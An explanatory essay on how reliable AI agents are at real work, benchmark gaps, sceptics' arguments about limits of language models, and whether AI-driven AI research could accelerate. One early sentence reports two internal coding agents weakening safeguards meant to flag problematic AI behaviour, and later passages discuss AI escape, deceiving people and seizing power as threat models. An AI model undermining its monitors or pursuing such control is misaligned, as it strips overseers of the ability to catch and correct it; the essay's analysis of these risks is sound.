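How easily an agent's work can be checked can matter more than how often it is right. An agent that is right half the time saves 23 minutes if there is an automatic test, while one that is right 95 per cent of the time wastes three minutes if the only way to check its report is to repeat the research.

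Skipping the check on the 95 per cent agent would save the analyst 55 minutes per report, but one report in twenty would be wrong. Leaving aside the analyst's own mistakes, skipping the check is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong report is equivalent to less than 55 / 0.05 = 1,100 minutes, or about 18 hours, of work. At 99 per cent reliability the limit rises to 92 hours. A flawed summary for a colleague may do much less harm than that, but one used to set the price of a takeover could do far more. Firms are therefore likely to let agents do low-stakes work unchecked long before they trust them with high-stakes work.

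Mistakes do more damage when other work depends on them. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, The Rundown AI reports, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it, and revised fourteen others. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which avoids much of this trouble. Most professions have no equivalent, so if AI produces ten times as many reports, people need more time to check them.

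Unsupervised agents can also damage the checks that catch mistakes. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

### Two tests of whole jobs

In autumn 2025, two new benchmarks tested AI on complete pieces of professional work, with very different results. OpenAI released GDPval in September, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks include writing a legal brief and drawing up a nursing care plan, and take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compare the AI's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which. At the launch, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as equal to or better than the expert in 48 per cent of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI's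 GPT-5.4 had reached 83 per cent.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Half of the projects took more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at the launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this score doesn't show what they can do in December 2026. But the two tests came out within weeks of each other, so improvements in AI cannot explain the gap between 48 and 2.5 per cent.

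The results diverge partly because the tasks involve different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the agent had to operate specialised software and tell whether the result looked right.

GDPval also gives the AI context that real jobs leave out. Each task comes with detailed instructions and the necessary files, and the AI has to answer only once. When OpenAI cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A high score on GDPval therefore shows that AI can often match an expert once somebody has defined the task, but in many jobs defining the task is a large part of the work.

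Larger projects also give an agent more chances to fail. A client may reject an otherwise good animation because one scene is missing. If a project has five parts and the agent does each one acceptably 48 per cent of the time, it will get all five right only 2.5 per cent of the time (0.48⁵). This matches Manus's score only by coincidence, because the freelance projects aren't made up of GDPval tasks and their parts don't fail independently. But the calculation shows how an agent can often do each part of a job acceptably and still rarely complete the whole job.

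By the same arithmetic, if success on each part rises from 48 to 83 per cent, success on the five-part project rises from 2.5 to 39 per cent. A low score on whole projects is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because AI could appear unable to do a job for years and then learn to do much of it within months.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company data

The author and investor Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the most influential forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. Naam estimates a model's time horizon from its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index and compares it with the horizon implied by the internal data. At 80 per cent success, the estimates from the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI soon automates AI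 research, the ratios are 111 and 114. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google.

Naam thinks forecasters did their best before real-world data existed. But he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's adjusted figure. If the midpoints of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's horizon curve to the October figures gives an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes, which agrees with Naam's figure, and a 50 per cent horizon of 2.2 hours. METR's latest 50 per cent horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours, so the gap at 50 per cent reliability is about 18-fold instead of 33-fold.

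One of three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the capabilities index may not be the right measure. Converting its scores into hours of work also adds another source of error. But METR's own results support a similar conclusion. Its 80 per cent horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50 per cent ones, so a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent success corresponds to about seven to ten hours at 80 per cent. That is 25 to 38 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The objection is stronger against Naam's largest ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These compare the companies' data with a horizon of 26.7 hours that he reconstructs for the best models on 1 September, which is about three times what METR's results suggest.

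Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls its secrecy irresponsible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The figures Anthropic does publish are hard to compare with those of other companies. Anthropic puts the share of AI development work that Claude leads at 26 per cent, and The Rundown AI reports that this share was below 1 per cent in February. But the figure counts tasks that Claude mostly did from a broad instruction while a person supervised, which is a looser standard than finishing them unaided. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI have similar scores on the capabilities index, so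 a thirtyfold lead in real work is implausible, though Anthropic could have a smaller lead that outsiders cannot measure.

The last objection on Naam's list is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that is really in someone else's system, or to pursue an idea that could never work, and a person would fail at these tasks too. METR's tests include far fewer impossible tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the same curve would give an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes on the rest, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to 12-fold. Impossible tasks could explain a large part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

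The two measures may also time different kinds of people. METR mostly times newcomers to a project, and on METR's own software newcomers took five to 18 times as long as the regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Together with impossible tasks, it could remove the gap almost entirely. Naam's multiples are therefore poor evidence that METR measured its tasks wrongly, but they are better evidence about jobs, because an employer deciding whether to replace someone cares how long the work takes that person rather than a newcomer.

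His claim about slow growth depends heavily on choosing 80 per cent. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's March figures shows how differently the two horizons have moved.

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Mid-2028 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | About 2038 |

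The 50 per cent horizon in real work has been growing more slowly than in METR's recent trend but faster than in its original one, when it doubled every seven months. If real-work growth continued at this rate, an 18-fold gap would mean a delay of less than two years. The 80 per cent horizon has hardly grown, so agents seem to have improved at long tasks much faster than they have become dependable at short ones.

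The 2038 date is very uncertain, however. OpenAI's figures cover tasks of two to eight hours, so the 16-minute horizon is a guess about tasks much shorter than any in the data. Sixteen minutes is also within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's length barely affects its difficulty for AI, which makes the estimate even less precise. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33 per cent instead of 35, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 24 minutes, and the projected date would have moved from 2038 to about the end of 2030.

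Naam is right that agents are much less dependable in real jobs than their benchmark results suggest, so it is premature to expect them to replace whole jobs unsupervised today. His evidence is much weaker on how long that will remain true. It is also less reassuring about loss of control than about employment, because hacking is among the easiest kinds of work to verify. An agent can immediately check whether it has broken into a computer, and can keep trying if it has not.

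## Whether present methods can reach human-level or superhuman AI

AI agents may be unreliable in real jobs because they are new, or because large language models lack something that more training of the same kind cannot supply. If something is missing, the rise in time horizons should eventually level off, and AI would stay short of human abilities until somebody invented it. Several prominent researchers believe something is missing, though they disagree about what.

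### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models do not understand the physical world. He accepts that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where the next step is fairly predictable. But he points out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, while any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours (remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

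In November, IT之家 reported the arithmetic behind his view. LeCun puts the text used to train a typical large model at 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of three bytes each, which he rounds up to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

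Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has seen as much raw data as the largest language models were trained on, and he concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation compares amounts of data, which is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from them. One second of vision looks much like the next, so most of the 115 terabytes is repetition, and children born blind develop human intelligence without any of it. Developers also now train leading models on images as well as text, and by trial and error on tasks that can be checked automatically. So even if LeCun is right about text, he could be wrong about the systems now on sale. His own company, AMI Labs, is trying to build "world models" that predict the results of actions. If it succeeds, it will have supplied what he thinks current methods lack, so his argument is more about which method will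 work than about how long it will take.

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks work well on cases like those in their training but become unreliable on others. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by giving five models 63 problems that required deriving published results in theoretical physics, and 43 that changed the conditions of a theory and asked what would follow. The models solved between 49 and 68 per cent of the first set. On the second, without tools, they scored between 19 and 74 per cent. At least one model did much worse when the conditions changed, as Marcus would expect, but the best score on the altered problems was higher than any score on the published ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and the models made conceptual errors even with tools. Still, weakness outside familiar cases seems to vary a lot between models,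 which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on all of them.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns against mistaking success at a narrow task for progress towards general intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that AI does not think or reason as people do, and that researchers need better ways to measure what it can do. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do other legal work, but a model may have passed in a different way, so its score is weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the job. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, adds that Mitchell now has mixed feelings about an AI test she used to like.

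Mitchell's warning is consistent with the gap between AI's scores on well-defined professional tasks and on whole freelance projects. It is a reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show a limit to what AI can do, because a system that reasons very differently from people could still replace a clerk or break into a bank's computers.

Cal Newport makes the broadest claim, that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that simply scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He does not list the missing innovations or estimate how long they would take, so his claim is hard to test. He also stresses that much of the most impressive AI, such as systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars, has little to do with language models. This is a good reason to doubt that language models can do everything, but it also means researchers already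 have other methods to combine with them.

### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

People who say that most experts share these doubts usually cite AAAI (2025), which surveyed AI researchers on whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. 76 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about; 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied AI. If between 31 and 55 per cent chose AGI, the 76 per cent represents about 110 to 200 people.

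The wording of the question matters more than the size of the sample. The question was only about scaling up current approaches, including those other than language models, so a researcher who expected one new idea to bring AGI within five years could have answered "very unlikely". The answers also predate March 2025. Since April 2025, the best time horizon on software tasks has risen from about two hours to roughly a working week.

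In the same survey, 62 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules of logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Some of the leading AI systems of 2026 combine a language model with a symbolic proof checker. The survey is therefore decent evidence that larger language models alone would not have been enough, but much weaker evidence about the systems companies are building now.

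According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, had no memory of particular past events, and were weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the real world. Yet the chapter on embodied AI, whose outlook is largely the same as LeCun's, found "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots with human-level intelligence.

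### Whether small errors must add up

One argument for a lasting limit needs only arithmetic, and LeCun made a well-known version of it in 2023. If each step of a task goes wrong with probability *e*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

An agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps and almost no chance of getting through 10,000. Long projects would then remain out of reach, however clever each step was.

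The argument assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake. If the agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, the chance becomes

(1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))^*n*

| Share of errors caught | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its mistakes can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, even if it makes mistakes as often as before. Better error-checking can therefore lengthen time horizons as much as making fewer mistakes can.

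OpenAI's records of the work its researchers delegate to AI agents allow a test of the original formula. If errors simply accumulated, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. In October, agents finished 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours without help, so they should have finished about 21 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, but they finished 35 per cent. In March, they should have finished 5 per cent of the longer tasks, but they finished 13 per cent.

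The formula is clearly too pessimistic, but error correction may be only part of the reason. If an agent finds some tasks easy and others impossible, its success rate will fall slowly as tasks get longer, even if it never corrects a mistake. GPT-5's results roughly fit this pattern, since it always completed many of the tasks and never completed many others. OpenAI's researchers may also delegate a long task only when it looks suitable.

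Mathematics is the clearest example of what checking can do. In November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance of all of them being sound would be about one in 24 million. Lean removes nearly all of that risk by rejecting any step that does not follow. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it.

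Few other kinds of work have checks this thorough. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe how, without such checks, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 got a sign wrong early in a set of linked physics problems and carried the mistake through the rest. An agent that checks its own work can also miss an error because it misunderstands the problem the same way both times. The arithmetic is still a good reason to expect trouble in long projects where mistakes are hard to see, but it cannot show that agents will never complete them.

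### The results of 2026

In 2021 critics coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model, meaning that it strings words together without understanding them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly revived the phrase in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reported Alpöge's announcement. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years.

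In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Riemann proof followed on 20 November, and within days Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says both November breakthroughs came within ten days. It also mentions a 16-year-old who has been solving combinatorial conjectures with AI on her laptop.

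In a more controlled test, Chandra and colleagues asked physics specialists for 50 research problems with unpublished answers. A world expert in the right subfield could typically solve one in about a day, but no physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the two open-weight models solved 27 and 21. Without internet access, Astra and Opus each solved 46, so they must have memorised a great deal of the research literature. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found that the experts' own solutions were wrong.

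The test is limited because Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each set of conditions, and some of the experts had used AI to prepare their solutions. Chandra and colleagues also call the tasks "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. But earlier low scores in physics may have been partly due to bad marking. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts regrade answers to leading physics benchmarks and found that the best models scored close to the maximum.

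These results rule out some of the simpler claims about AI's limits, such as that it only repeats its training text. A system that did so could not have proved new theorems. The results do not show that AI can do everything a mathematician or physicist does, so the sceptics have concentrated on how AI produced them.

### How far the sceptics' reply reaches

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it brings AGI much closer. He argues that Claude needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Claude also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years translating into Lean, and medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the achievement to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the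 world chess champion in 1997 but turned out to be of little use for anything else.

AI needed far more guidance for the Riemann hypothesis than for other results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of them produced with one prompt each. Chandra and colleagues note that some people who prompted AI to solve open problems had no formal mathematical training. People still choose most of the questions, but AI no longer always needs an expert to guide it to the answer.

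The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because IBM built that computer to play chess and it could do nothing else. Chandra and colleagues tested ordinary commercial agents, which customers mostly use for programming. These agents can also do research-level physics, which suggests much more general ability than Deep Blue had. It does not show that they can negotiate a contract, an example Marcus quotes.

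His best point is that mathematical results are easy to check, which helps both in training a model and in verifying its finished work. The physics test separates these two benefits, because only the graders had the answers and no program told Astra that it was right before it submitted its work. So a model can become reliable at a kind of task through training, and then do new tasks of that kind without anyone checking its work.

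Much depends on how many kinds of work allow that training. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, who expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". He points out that this includes making AI better at making AI. It also includes most hacking and much engineering.

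In other fields, checks are slow and expensive. A company may need five years to learn whether a takeover was wise, and it can't go back and try the alternative. A model could practise a programming task a million times in that period. Many jobs fall in between, such as bookkeeping, where a program can confirm that the totals match but not that someone recorded every sale. Marcus's reply is therefore more reassuring about managers and negotiators than about programmers, and it provides very little reassurance about cyberattacks.

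De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think a proof should give people insight, and nobody yet understands this one, which would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but we can learn little from it about what AI can do. An attack on a power grid would work just as well if nobody understood it. For anyone worried about control, a correct result that people cannot follow is a bad sign, because people then have to rely on machines to check other machines' work.

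### Four abilities still in dispute

Lacking an ability makes AI safer only if the harm requires that ability. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in this year's hacking incidents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". If so, better engineering is what would prevent such incidents, since the agents did the damage without any model of the physical world.

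The table covers the abilities sceptics most often say AI lacks. Some measurements date from 2025, so they may understate what current systems can do.

| Ability | Measurement | Importance for loss of control | Importance for mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | On METR's own software, agents did about as well as newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff | Moderate | High |
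| Learning from few examples | Large models train on at least 20 trillion tokens, which would take one person over 450,000 years to read | Moderate | Low for common jobs, high for rare ones |
| Judgement without feedback | METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed useful | High | Moderate |
| Physical work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee | High for extinction, lower for losing control | High |

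**Learning on the job.** A model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it does not gain experience as an employee does. It can keep notes and reread them, which works for facts such as a client's preferences but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words. This is a large part of why firms still need experienced staff. A system hiding from its developers would also have to adapt to unfamiliar networks, although hacking gives it quick feedback on what works. A model that kept learning would bring a new risk, because it could drift from the behaviour its testers had approved.

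**Learning from few examples.** The reading time in the table assumes 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. No employer could train a person that way, but an AI company has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. If an occupation employs a million people, it can be worth collecting thousands of times more examples than a human trainee would need. It probably isn't worth it for a job that has few records and is done by only fifty people. An AI trying to escape would also have few examples to learn from, since it would face defences it had never seen and might get only one attempt.

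**Judgement without feedback.** METR's tests show some improvement in AI's judgement when feedback is scarce, but nobody can measure the rate well. In physics, Chandra and colleagues find that agents propose dull problems and, when a question is too hard, are poor at switching to a simpler one that is just as interesting. They acknowledge that they cannot quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. A long campaign to gain power would depend on this kind of judgement, because an AI would get few clear signs of whether its plan was working until people tried to stop it. Poor judgement is therefore one of the better reasons to think a deliberate takeover is still some way off. It protects jobs less reliably, because a firm might need only one person with good judgement to direct agents that do the work of ten.

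Data centres need power stations, spare parts and people to install them. Until robots can do that work, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running, so it would have a strong reason to keep people alive. It could still take control from them by paying or deceiving the people whose labour it needed. This dependence on human labour also doesn't protect against a person who uses AI to make a biological weapon and does not care what happens afterwards.

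If machines take over accounting but not nursing or plumbing, displaced office workers can still move into physical jobs, though retraining takes time and the extra applicants may push wages down. LeCun's standard of a car that can drive anywhere is too strict for judging when physical jobs are at risk. A taxi company can replace its drivers once its cars can handle the cities it serves, and Newport himself notes that cars already drive themselves through crowded streets.

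## Whether AI that does AI research will close the distance quickly

Yann LeCun and Cal Newport both expect human-level AI to need ideas that nobody has had yet. The field's past pace reflects what human researchers could do, so it stops being a guide to when those ideas will arrive if AI systems take over much of the research. If recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, happens quickly, superintelligence could be only a year or two away even if it is far beyond today's systems. The size of the gap is a better guide to the wait if that process is slow or doesn't happen.

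In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

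Good's argument gives a reason to think each machine could build a better one, but it doesn't establish how long each round of improvement would take. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, the rounds will get longer.

### A model of the loop

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let *I* be all the research that has gone into it so far. The simplest model is

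*S* = *I*^*r*

where *r* is the return to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research doubles the quality of the software. Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so the pace of research is proportional to *S*.

After each doubling of *S*, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did. It therefore takes

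2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 6 weeks | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With *r* at 1.5, *S* would become infinite about six months after the tenth doubling, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth before then. Progress is exponential if *r* is 1, and if *r* is lower, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

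The model does not estimate how many doublings separate today's systems from superintelligence. It also leaves out people, who currently do much of the research with AI speeding them up. Even if *r* is below 1, progress could therefore become much faster for a while as AI adds a large amount of research labour at once, though this burst would fade.

### Estimates of the return to research

Measuring *r* requires long records of both research effort and software quality, and AI companies publish little of either. The best data come from computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, with a standard error of 0.15. This gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.54 to 1.12, which is consistent with both fading and explosive growth. The paper calls the wider evidence inconclusive and recommends preparing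 for the explosive case. Chess programs are very different from language models, so even a precise figure for chess would be a weak guide to *r* for language models.

A newer estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two kinds of progress that a single *r* combines. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given number of chips produces on those tasks. The simple model assumes that quantity can replace quality. If so, Tadepalli points out, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

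In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, companies can run ever more AI researchers, but the tasks AI can't do limit total research output. With the values Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour raises that output only about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90 per cent. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

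An intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability from the growth of METR's time horizons and gets 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations.

An explosion in this technical sense need not be fast. If *r* is 1.07 in the simple model, each doubling takes only 4 per cent less time than the last, and ten doublings take about eight years instead of ten. Tadepalli also deliberately leaves out two possible obstacles, the computing power needed to train models and to run experiments, so the 49 per cent is not a forecast.

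### Whether chips set the limit

Many sceptics of an intelligence explosion think the need to run experiments will hold it back. Suppose testing an idea takes two days of programming and five days of running the experiment on a large group of chips. If AI does the programming instantly, the test still takes five days. Researchers could test more ideas at once, but they would need more chips, and nobody can build chip factories and power stations as quickly as software.

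They could also use the extra labour to get more out of each experiment, by choosing more carefully what to run, testing ideas on smaller models or finding bugs early. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion is possible if the elasticity between labour and computing power is above 1, because plentiful AI labour can then make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then need returns so high that human researchers could have caused one without AI.

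*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms depend on experimental computing power and that labour makes no difference. It adopts this extreme assumption mainly because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. If it were true, a million AI researchers would not speed up progress, which would depend on how fast companies could add chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

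The most detailed evidence on whether the loop has begun comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

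METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. How much progress has sped up depends partly on the choice of scale, as Lewis's objection to such measures implies.

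The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared could explain the results for public models alone, but the results for internal models are hard to explain that way.

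Most of the team concluded, partly from other evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A speedup of 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them.

The team was less sure about the cause, though it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

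Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic withheld most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The speed of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's calculation, so some of the data most useful for settling the argument probably already exist but are secret. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust.

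Anthropic gave a similar estimate in August, saying publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

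That threshold is twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly responsible for the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon cross the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had already done so, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

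### Why faster coding is not faster discovery

Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to disclose its exact questions and how long people had spent answering them.

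Counts of code are more objective but measure only part of the job. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Suppose a researcher spent 60 per cent of their time coding and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475 as long, so the researcher is about 2.1 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the researcher only 2.5 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models and found that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

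Researchers who get more done with AI still have to find ideas that work. One researcher told METR that coding up an idea often used to take a day or more, so some ideas were never tested, and that people now try many more with AI's help. Many of those ideas will fail, and someone has to decide which results to pursue. OpenAI said in September that its overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in its researchers' code and experiments.

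Cotra works in the opposite direction, from METR's estimate of overall progress to how much faster the researchers must be. Progress comes from using more computing power in training and from better software. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experimental chips grows as before, tripling the pace requires 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. Since researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas, the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold, which is close to what the staff reported.

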